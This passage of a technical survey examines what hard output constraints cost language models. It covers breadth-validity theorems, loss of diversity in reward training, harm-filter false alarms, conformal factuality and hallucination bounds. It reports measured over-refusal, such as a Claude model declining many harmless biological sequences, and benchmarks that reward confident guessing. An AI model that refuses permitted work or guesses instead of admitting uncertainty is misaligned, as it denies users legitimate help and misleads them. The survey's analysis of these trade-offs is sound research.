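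Reasoning also takes time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 159 tokens per problem with CRANE, compared with 27 when masking allowed only a formula. Draft-conditioned decoding took 13% to 46% longer than ordinary masking on MATH500. The trigger method usually added only 10 to 20 tokens and 0.5 to 1.5 seconds compared with a free-text answer.

### Rules that cover the reasoning too

A developer can apply a rule to only the final part of the output if whoever relies on the rule sees only that part. This is usually true of format rules. A database, for example, needs a valid query and never receives the model's reasoning. The same is true of programs that expect output matching a JSON schema or an answer from a fixed list.

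If a ban on certain content applies to everything the model writes, the draft must comply as well as the final answer. For example, if an application must never reveal a customer's address, a draft that contains the address breaks the rule as soon as a user can read the draft or the program sends it to another company's service. Deleting the draft before anyone sees it satisfies a rule about what users read, but not one about what the system may generate or store.

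Extending the checker to the draft restores the guarantee. This doesn't necessarily bring back the TC0 limit, because a model barred from using a few words can still reason at any length. But masking can then distort the reasoning, much as the ban on the letter "i" led a model to write "necktube" instead of "necktie".

A free draft makes a required format more likely, but if it contains banned content, it can make that content more likely in the final part too. Suppose the model concludes in its draft that the soup was bad, but the final sentence must not contain "bad". After "The soup was", the model might give "bad" a probability of 0.95, "not" 0.03 and "good" 0.02. Masking removes "bad" and raises "good" to 0.4, so 40% of the time the model writes that the soup was good, the opposite of what it concluded in the draft.

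## Validity against variety when the rule must be learned

If a program can check a rule exactly, rejection sampling can still produce every valid output that the base model can. A hard guarantee then doesn't reduce breadth, meaning how much of the set of valid outputs a generator can produce.

No program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence about the world is true, and a language model has to learn what is true largely from the examples in its training text. It produces falsehoods if it generalizes too far from those examples, and leaves out much that is true if it stays too close to them. Since 2024, computer scientists have studied this tension in a simple mathematical model.

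### Generation in the limit

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes learning from examples as a game between an adversary and an algorithm. Both know a list of candidate rules, each of which permits infinitely many outputs. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered. The adversary secretly picks one rule and shows the algorithm one permitted output per step. The adversary chooses the order, but every permitted output must eventually appear.

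After each example, the algorithm must produce a permitted output that the adversary has not yet shown. It can test any output against any rule on the list, but it is not given the correct rule or feedback on whether its own outputs are valid. It generates in the limit if it makes no more errors after some finite step.

Suppose each rule permits all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. After seeing 12, 7 and 30, the algorithm can safely output 31 without finding the starting point, because every rule that permits the examples also permits 31.

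Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm generates in the limit for every countable list. This is surprising because identifying the adversary's rule is usually impossible. Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can always identify the rule, even for regular languages, the sets of texts that a finite automaton can check. Angluin later worked out exactly which lists make identification possible.

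The algorithm keeps a chain of candidate rules that fit all the examples so far, each at least as strict as the one before. The right rule eventually enters this chain and stays there. Every later candidate permits only outputs that the right rule also permits, so using one is safe. Because the algorithm cannot detect when it has passed the right rule, it keeps moving to stricter candidates. It stops making errors, but its outputs may come from an ever smaller part of the permitted set.

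### One forbidden number

Suppose the permitted set is either all positive whole numbers or all of them except one unknown number, and the examples so far are 2, 9, 4, 1 and 7.

A cautious generator produces only numbers larger than every example, which here means 10 and above. If 20 is the forbidden number, this generator can still make an error. But the adversary must eventually show a number above 20, and from then on the generator can't produce 20. The same reasoning applies to any forbidden number, so the generator eventually stops making errors. However, it currently leaves out 3, 5, 6 and 8, at least three of which are permitted.

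A generator that can produce every number not yet shown misses no valid unseen number. But if there is a forbidden number, the adversary never shows it, so the generator will always be able to produce it.

No generator can always end up with exactly the permitted numbers that the adversary has not shown. Suppose the adversary shows the numbers in order but skips 1. If the generator never excludes 1, the adversary never shows it, so 1 is forbidden and the generator never becomes valid. If the generator does exclude 1 at some step, the adversary shows 1 and starts skipping another number, and it repeats this whenever the generator excludes the skipped number. If this happens infinitely often, the adversary shows every number, so all of them are permitted and the generator has wrongly excluded a permitted number infinitely many times.

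The task is difficult when the requirement covers everything the generator could produce at a given moment. If the generator only has to produce one number per step, it can always choose the smallest number that neither player has used. It then makes at most one error in the whole game, and the two players together eventually use every permitted number. The stricter requirement applies here because a hard guarantee covers every output a model could give at a given moment.

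### Validity and full breadth together

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that the same conflict arises for most lists of rules. They draw examples at random from a probability distribution that covers the whole permitted set, so the result doesn't depend on an adversary choosing the order. A generator is valid in the limit if the chance that it can produce anything forbidden falls to zero as the number of examples grows. It has full breadth in the limit if the chance that it can produce every permitted output not among the examples rises to one. For any list on which no algorithm can identify the right rule, no generator can achieve both validity and full breadth in the limit.

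Angluin's condition determines which lists allow an algorithm to identify the right rule. Every rule on the list must have a finite set of telltale examples, meaning permitted outputs that no stricter rule on the list also permits in full. The rule "all whole numbers" has no such set if the list also includes every rule that forbids just one number. Any finite set of examples leaves out some number, and the rule that forbids only that number permits the whole set.

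The original theorem applies when a program can decide whether the generator can produce a given text. This is true of every generator that writes one token at a time, including a language model connected to tools such as a code interpreter. If such a generator had both validity and variety, it would reveal enough about the permitted set to identify the right rule, which is impossible for these lists.

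An ordinary language model gives every text some probability, so it avoids the conflict: it has full breadth but not validity. The theorem matters once a developer tries to remove the forbidden texts using only permitted examples.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently proved that even a weaker kind of breadth is impossible for a list of regular languages they constructed. In this weaker version, the examples stop at some point and the generator continues alone. Its outputs from before and after that point, together with the examples, must cover the permitted set.

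In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that the original theorem holds for all generators, without the condition about a deciding program. They also consider a relaxed form of breadth, in which a generator may leave out a finite number of permitted outputs. The cautious number generator achieves this relaxed breadth because at any step it leaves out only numbers below its largest example. Some lists therefore allow relaxed breadth but not full breadth. The list of all regular languages allows neither.

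The advantage disappears if the generator must eventually stop changing, as a model does when its training ends. In the number example, a generator that leaves out only finitely many numbers must include some that the adversary has not shown. The adversary can then skip one of these, which forces the generator to change again, and can repeat this forever.

### Examples of what is forbidden

Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and full breadth are compatible for every countable list if the generator also receives negative examples, meaning outputs labelled as forbidden. In the number example, the generator can include every number until it receives the forbidden one with its label, and then remove it. If no number is forbidden, including every number was correct from the start.

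Kalavasis and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for using human feedback in alignment tuning. The support is limited because the number generator relies on the forbidden number eventually appearing with the correct label, while human raters see a tiny share of the possible outputs and sometimes mislabel them.

Rules that come as programs are much easier to handle because a checker can label any output on request. Charikar and Pabbaraju study a case between having such a checker and having only examples, where the algorithm may ask at each step whether an output of its choice is permitted. For some lists, the algorithm can use these questions to become reliable after a number of examples that is fixed in advance, which is impossible without the questions.

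### How much breadth is possible

Full breadth is an all-or-nothing requirement. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead measure the share of permitted outputs that the algorithm produces over the whole game. They list the permitted outputs in a fixed order and calculate this share among the first N. The lower density is, roughly, the lowest level the share keeps returning to as N grows.

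A valid generator can score as low as zero on this measure. Suppose the cautious number generator outputs one number per step, always the next one above every number used so far. The adversary alternates between powers of ten and the smallest number not yet shown: 10, 1, 100, 2, 1,000, 3 and so on. The generator then produces only ten of the first million numbers, and its density is zero. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can also have a density of zero.

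Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that generates in the limit with a lower density of at least 1/8 on every countable list. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised this to 1/2. No algorithm can guarantee more, even if it knows the rule from the start, because it may not repeat examples and the adversary can show about half of the permitted outputs before the algorithm gets to them.

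This result is less reassuring for a model whose training has stopped, because density counts outputs over an endless game. Kleinberg and Wei also studied algorithms that name a candidate rule at every step and eventually name only rules at least as strict as the right one. On some lists, any such algorithm must keep returning to rules that permit almost none of the right outputs. If training stopped when the algorithm had just named one of these rules, the generator would be very narrow.

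Real training text also contains only some true statements. If the adversary shows only part of the permitted set, and that part has a lower density of α, the best guaranteed output density is α/2. For example, if the training examples cover 10% of the permitted outputs in this sense, the best guarantee is 5%. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) achieves the same α/2 guarantee with a simpler algorithm.

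Tolerating some errors might allow more variety. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets the algorithm keep making errors forever and limits only how often they occur. Even a limiting rate of zero allows infinitely many errors. If they occur at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, there are 10 in the first 100 steps and 1,000 in the first million, so the rate falls toward zero.

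Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every error rate above zero and every density up to 1/2, there is a collection of rules on which an algorithm can achieve that combination, but no algorithm can achieve a lower error rate or a higher density. For another collection, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but its density is zero, and allowing errors does not raise it. For a third, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid output.

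These collections are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include every rule in them. Programs are finite texts, so all the rules that programs can check do fit in an infinite list. The collections must therefore contain rules that no program can check. Countable collections have no such hierarchy, because an algorithm can always reach a density of 1/2 and eventually stop making errors. The hierarchy proves that accepting more errors need not increase variety, but it is little evidence of how errors and variety are related in language models.

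### What this means for real models

The positive results show that errors stop after a finite number of steps, but this is not a hard guarantee because in general there is no way to tell when they have stopped. The exception is a finite list of candidate rules, for which Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to end the errors. For instance, if one candidate rule permits all texts and the other permits only texts of even length, the algorithm can be valid from the start by writing only texts of even length.

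The impossibility results assume infinitely many possible outputs. Any real system has a maximum output length and therefore finitely many outputs, but there are far too many to show them all during training, so the assumption is a reasonable simplification. The theorems don't determine how much breadth a model loses after a given amount of training, however, and they don't give a minimum error rate, unlike results that link hallucination to calibration (how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies). They also assume that every training example is valid, whereas real training text contains falsehoods.

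The theorems treat an output with a probability of one in a billion the same as a common one. A generator that includes every number can make the forbidden one extremely rare and still have full breadth. For many learned rules, the theorems therefore rule out combining full breadth with a hard guarantee, but not with a very low error rate. A model that can produce every valid output may also give nearly all of them negligible probability, so users would see little variety.

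### Variety lost in training

This second kind of loss can occur even when an exact checker exists. Developers often use a checker to train a model, giving a reward of 1 for each valid output and 0 for the rest. A model that always gives the same valid answer gets the full reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the training signal depends on whether an answer is correct, not on how the model spreads probability among correct answers.

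The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes

share of valid outputs − β × KL(model, base)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the ideal solution approaches the conditioned distribution as β approaches zero. But a softmax model can't reach that distribution exactly, and the objective may prefer a narrow model to a broad one that is much closer to it.

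In Dymetman's example, the base model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to three valid answers and 0.25 to each of two invalid answers. The table compares two models that training might produce.

| | Probabilities of the valid answers | Share valid | KL divergence from base, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned distribution | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Broad model | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 93% | 0.44 |
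| Narrow model | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 98% | 1.22 |

The narrow model's validity is 0.05 higher, and its penalty is larger by 0.78 × β. It therefore scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064, even though it gives one answer nearly all the time. Weakening the penalty to get more valid outputs can therefore eliminate most of the variety.

This explains the loss that Kruszewski and colleagues found with GRPO. Their own training method can use the opposite direction of the KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for leaving out valid answers, or a compromise between the two.

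### Variety lost to templates and formats

Chat models usually receive each prompt inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five small chat models on nine open-ended tasks, both with the template and with only the plain instruction. Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The table shows the average difference in meaning between responses to the same prompt, where 0 means identical.

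| Model | Stories, template | Stories, plain | Explanations, template | Explanations, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

In one test, Yun and colleagues asked for 1,024 random news items. With the template, nearly all were about science, while the plain instruction also produced sport, health and politics. Sampling at a higher temperature increased variety, but less so with the template. Asking the model to be creative raised variety above the level of the plain prompt for travel recommendations, hardly changed it for stories, and reduced it by more than half for book recommendations.

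Dropping the template can also make responses worse. Yun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the template, and it solved 39% of GSM8K problems with the template and 24% without it. On a programming test, the model did better without the template, scoring 30% instead of 16%. When they trained the same base model on plain instructions instead, it solved 44% of the GSM8K problems without a template. But its variety on the story task from the table was 0.40, which is closer to the template-trained model's 0.36 with the template than to its 0.47 with plain prompts. Some of the extra variety may come from prompting a model in a way it was not trained for.

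Data formats have a smaller effect, which varies by format. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asking for XML made answers more alike, about as much as asking for JSON did. YAML and CSV (a plain table format) had no reliable effect, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. The paper's explanation, that developers train models to use JSON and XML when they call tools, seems plausible but is untested.

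The clearest case was the prompt "Pick a word". Across all 44 models, "serendipity" made up 41% of answers in ordinary text and 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Each model repeated itself only slightly more often in JSON, so the main change was that different models gave the same answer more often. A developer who uses a single model may notice little difference in variety, though the answers themselves can change. Claude Fable 5, for example, never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary text and always did in JSON.

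None of these tests enforced the format, but the same paper also compared asking for JSON with strictly enforcing it on the 36 models that supported strict enforcement. Asking for JSON lowered the average surprisal of the answers by 0.22 bits, and enforcing it lowered the average by only another 0.03 bits. As in the GUARD experiments, the prompt reduced variety more than enforcement did. However, providers enforce schemas in different ways, and the paper reports only the average.

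## Truth and harm, which no checker decides perfectly

Developers often want to rule out false statements or dangerous instructions, but no program can decide exactly which outputs those are. The usual checker is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to score how likely an output is to be harmful or false. A program can compare that score with a threshold exactly, so developers can easily give a hard guarantee that no output scores above 0.5. But the guarantee covers only the score, which can be wrong. The filter still lets through harmful outputs that score low and blocks harmless ones that score high.

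### Why catching everything means blocking nearly everything

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. A filter that detects 99% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones lets 100 harmful outputs through and blocks 9,900 good ones. Half of what it blocks is good, because good outputs are so much more common. Suppose a stricter threshold raises detection to 99.99% and false alarms to 10%. One harmful output gets through, and the filter blocks 99,000 good ones. The stricter threshold therefore stops 99 more harmful outputs and blocks 89,100 more good ones, or 900 for each harmful output stopped.

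The loss in quality grows this steeply because the scores of good and harmful outputs overlap. We can reproduce the figures above by assuming that the scores of good outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of harmful outputs follow one with mean 4.07 and standard deviation 0.75. Lowering the threshold under the same assumption gives the last two rows of the table.

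| Threshold | Harmful outputs detected | Harmful outputs let through, on average | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99% | 100 | 9,900 (1%) |
| 1.28 | 99.99% | 1 | 99,000 (10%) |
| 0.50 | 99.9999% | 0.01 | about 304,000 (31%) |
| −0.14 | 99.999999% | 0.0001 | about 550,000 (56%) |

A bell curve never reaches zero, so in this example only a filter that blocks everything catches every harmful output. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the same problem arises whenever a harmful output can score as low as the most harmless ones.

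The smallest change to the model is again −ln Z, where Z is now the share of outputs that pass the filter. A perfect filter would require a change of 0.010 nats here. The filter with 99% detection requires 0.020, and the one with 99.99% requires 0.115. Everything above 0.010 is due to the classifier's errors, so a better classifier would reduce it.

### Deleting doubtful claims

For truth, a statistical guarantee is possible under certain assumptions. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method called conformal factuality, which deletes the least certain parts of an answer:

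1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring program gives each claim a confidence score.
3. People check the claims in a set of sample answers, and the program uses the results to choose a threshold.
4. In each new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores below the threshold and joins the rest into a text.

Suppose an answer makes three claims about Abraham Lincoln: that he was the 16th US president (score 0.9), that he is best known for ending slavery (0.7) and that he was born in Idaho (0.4). Lincoln was born in Kentucky, so any threshold above 0.4 removes the only false claim.

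To choose the threshold, the program finds this "safe" level for each of n sample answers and sorts the levels from lowest to highest. If α is the error rate the developer will tolerate, the program uses the level at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 sample answers and α = 0.1, that is the 90th. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that for a new answer

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

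The proof assumes that the sample questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new answer's safe level is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is no higher than the chosen level with probability 90/100.

The guarantee applies to whole answers, and with α = 0.1 up to one answer in ten may still contain a false claim. It is also an average over possible sets of sample answers. In the experiments, which used small sets, the actual rate of such answers varied from set to set with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), none of the sample levels is high enough and the program deletes everything. A guarantee of zero errors therefore produces an empty answer, however many samples people check.

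Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored each claim mainly by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question. For biographies, deleting around half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims produced a similar rise.

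### How much newer methods delete

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes how the program decides which claims to keep. Its method, MACI, scores each claim by combining the judgements of three language models. It starts with the claim most likely to be true and keeps adding claims as long as the product of their scores stays above a threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims.

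They compared MACI with the original method and with one by Cherian and colleagues (2024), which extends the guarantee to subgroups of prompts (*Conformal Policy Control*, 2026). The table gives the share of claims each method deleted when the target was for 80%, 90% or 95% of answers to contain no false claim.

| Answers and method | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Mohri and Hashimoto | 94% | 98% | 99% |
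| Medical, Cherian and colleagues | 44% | 69% | 82% |
| Medical, MACI | 29% | 50% | 70% |
| Biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Biographies, Cherian and colleagues | 81% | 89% | 94% |
| Biographies, MACI | 57% | 75% | 87% |

The original method does far worse here than in its own paper, where it kept about half of the claims in biographies at the 80% target. The two experiments used different answers and probably different scores, and the newer comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, so the size of MACI's advantage is uncertain. The effect of a stricter target is clearer. Even with MACI, raising the target from 80% to 95% more than doubled the share of medical claims deleted.

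A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for some groups of answers. At the 80% target, the original method left only true claims in 73% of the medical answers with the highest risk of error and in 84% of those with the lowest. MACI calibrates a separate threshold for each group and came within one percentage point of the target in both.

### When new questions differ from the sample

Exchangeability fails if users ask harder questions than those in the calibration sample. Noh and colleagues tested this by calibrating MACI mostly on easy medical questions and applying it mostly to hard ones. With a target of 80%, between 65% and 77% of answers contained only true claims, depending on the risk group. Reweighting the sample to resemble the new questions raised the range to 75–84%. Reweighting can also cause many more claims to be deleted. In the medium-risk group at the 95% target,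 it raised the share of answers with only true claims from 87% to 96%, but the share of claims deleted rose from 58% to 81%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in systems that give the model reference documents (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*). When they calibrated the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model, factuality could fall below the target, with the largest drop in mathematics. Adding plausible false claims to the answers also broke the guarantee. Including such claims in the calibration sample restored it but left many more answers empty. Empty answers count as fully true under the theorem, so Chen and colleagues propose reporting the share of answers that are not empty and whether the remaining text still answers the question.

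They also found that a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim did about as well as language models that needed over 100 times as much computation.

Deleting claims separately can break a chain of reasoning, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the program deletes "x = 4" and keeps "so x² = 16", the reader can't follow the argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be true and to form a coherent argument. The guarantee then depends on knowing which claims follow from which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this information may be unavailable in practice. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) instead returns several answers with a guarantee that at least one is probably correct, but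 the user has to work out which.

### Facts that appear only once

All of these methods remove errors after the model has made them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that good training can itself lead a model to make errors. The theorem applies to models that are calibrated, in the sense that the statements they generate with a given probability occur about that often in real text.

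The theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday is stated only once. By a classic statistical estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text will then give birthdays that are not in the training data. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about 20% of its probability to such birthdays. For each of these people, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the training data doesn't show which is right, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

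Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With s = 0.2 and E = 364, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ for 100 million examples and 0.08 − δ for one million. The 2023 version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that product is 0.82, so the 2023 version gives no useful bound.

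The theorem assumes error-free training data and correct answers that are random and independent of each other. Errors in real training text would probably lead to more false statements. The theorem doesn't apply to facts that follow a rule, such as sums, and it gives little reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result for calibrated models, whose rate of false statements is roughly the probability of facts missing from the training data. It also adds more lower bounds.

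Kalai and Vempala say that their 2023 result does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the paper's title. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes anything up. The inequality shows that such a program can't be calibrated. If the error rate is zero, δ must be at least 0.18 in the example with 100 million birthdays. A guarantee of truth therefore forces the model away from the distribution of its training text, even if that text contains no errors. Few users would object to losing invented birthdays, so this change to the distribution is clearly not a loss of quality.

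### The price of "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess has a better expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is then p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

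*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* measures what four models from 2025 lose by abstaining. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
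|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones in every model. It reduced GPT-5's right answers by 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. But a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong, so the check is far from a guarantee. The models abstained more when the question stated a higher threshold, though not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

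Rewards can teach a language model to withhold an answer, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens and training can make it more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this with moderate rewards for abstaining, which significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation based on incentives. It correctly says that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, but this doesn't support its conclusion that rewards can change the style of the output but not stop the model from inventing things.

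A stronger objection is that models can't tell precisely which of their answers are wrong. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. What matters is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and calculated how many right answers it must withhold to reduce its error rate to 5%:

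| AUROC | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

Several of the published values come from old models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may separate right answers from wrong ones better. The simulation is consistent with the measured results. In those, the consistency check cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate among the questions it answered from 28% to 13%, but also discarded 14% of its right answers. Removing the first errors sacrifices fairly few right answers, but removing further errors sacrifices more, as the remaining wrong answers look more like right ones.

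Yona and colleagues suggest that models should express uncertainty instead of withholding the answer. "It may be 1847, but I'm not sure" gives the reader a useful guess and is less misleading if the date is wrong. The hedge helps people more than software, because a program that copies the date into a database will probably drop it. A rule against false dates would also still count a wrong date as a violation, even with the hedge.

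*Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives a theoretical condition under which it makes sense to abstain as often as a guarantee against wrong answers would require. In its scoring system, abstaining is better than answering with a confidence below t. If t is at least 1/2, a learner that never gives a wrong answer achieves the best possible worst-case score, so a rule against wrong answers does not lower that score. The rule still limits how many questions the system can answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) analyses the trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions as a limit on what programs can compute.

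### What harm filters cost ordinary users

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect filter for harmful behaviour in programs, and filters for harmful text rely on classifiers that miss some of it and block some harmless text. How often they block harmless requests depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check both what users ask and what the model writes. In ordinary use they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The false-alarm rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. A filter with a low average rate can therefore still block many legitimate questions from chemists, because theirs look most like harmful ones. Anthropic attributes much of the problem to the classifier's limited ability, since larger classifiers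 generally made fewer such errors at the same level of protection. Larger classifiers also need more computing.

A model's own refusals show a similar trade-off. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins and others harmless, and recorded how often each model refused.

| Model | Declined, toxins | Declined, harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
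| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 declined slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8 but nearly six times as many harmless sequences, so much of its over-refusal seems avoidable. Haiku 4.5 had no over-refusal because it declined nothing. *BioFirewall* warns against treating a refusal as a correct detection, because a model can decline a whole topic without assessing the sequence.

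Redrawing the output works well for formats but may not help here. If the filter reacts to the topic, it will probably block every answer to a legitimate question about toxins, and the user will get only the fallback.

The reasoning behind conformal factuality can also limit how many harmful outputs a filter misses. Suppose a developer collects n harmful outputs, sorts the filter's scores for them from lowest to highest, and blocks every output that scores at least as high as the k-th. If a new harmful output is exchangeable with the collected ones, the probability that it gets through is at most k/(n + 1). With 999 examples and k = 10, the limit is 1%. A limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 examples, and no finite number gives a limit of zero.

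This bound doesn't limit false alarms, which depend on how many good outputs score above the same threshold. It also requires people to label the examples correctly. The exchangeability assumption is harder to justify for harm than for factual questions, because some users deliberately look for outputs that the filter will miss, and those outputs won't resemble the ones the developer collected.

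## What laws and standards require of model outputs

A stricter filter misses less harmful content but blocks more good text, so the wording of a legal duty affects how much good text a provider has to block. A law can forbid an output outright, cap how often it may occur, or require only reasonable efforts to prevent it. China's standard for generative AI sets numerical limits. Rules in the EU and California rely mostly on judgement and effort, and the relevant texts changed in 2026.

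### China's limits on both kinds of error

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, it sets the standard for the security assessment in China's rules on generative AI. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but officials can use it when they register AI services, so providers have a strong reason to follow it.

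The standard lists 31 risks. They include incitement to subvert the state, several kinds of discrimination, infringement of copyright and invasion of privacy. Providers build banks of test questions, update them at least monthly, and draw random samples from them:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
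| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The percentages are the same in both versions, but the 2024 document made all three limits requirements. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% pass rate is in the main text, and the refusal limits are in an appendix of reference methods. The main text instead requires the model to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and answer all others, without setting a numerical limit.

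A provider can't meet both refusal limits by refusing everything, answering everything or refusing at random, because no single refusal rate is both above 95% and below 5%. The provider therefore needs a model or filter that can tell the two kinds of question apart. If the scores for both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, meeting both limits takes an AUROC of about 0.99, which is close to perfect separation. That is demanding, though less so if the forbidden questions are as obvious as the main text suggests.

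The bank of permitted questions has to cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. These subjects are close to the forbidden ones, so the questions test for over-refusal where it is most likely. For instance, a filter that blocked every mention of separatism could also block ordinary questions about history.

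The limits are also weaker than they look. The 2024 document allowed providers to run the assessment themselves with their own question banks, and nothing stopped them from choosing easy questions. A model can also avoid refusing by giving a bland, useless answer. For helpfulness and accuracy, the standard calls only for technical measures to improve them.

A passing sample isn't a statistical guarantee either. A model whose true pass rate is 89% has about a one in six chance of reaching 90% in a sample of 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%, a provider could allow at most about 84 failures in the sample, not 100.

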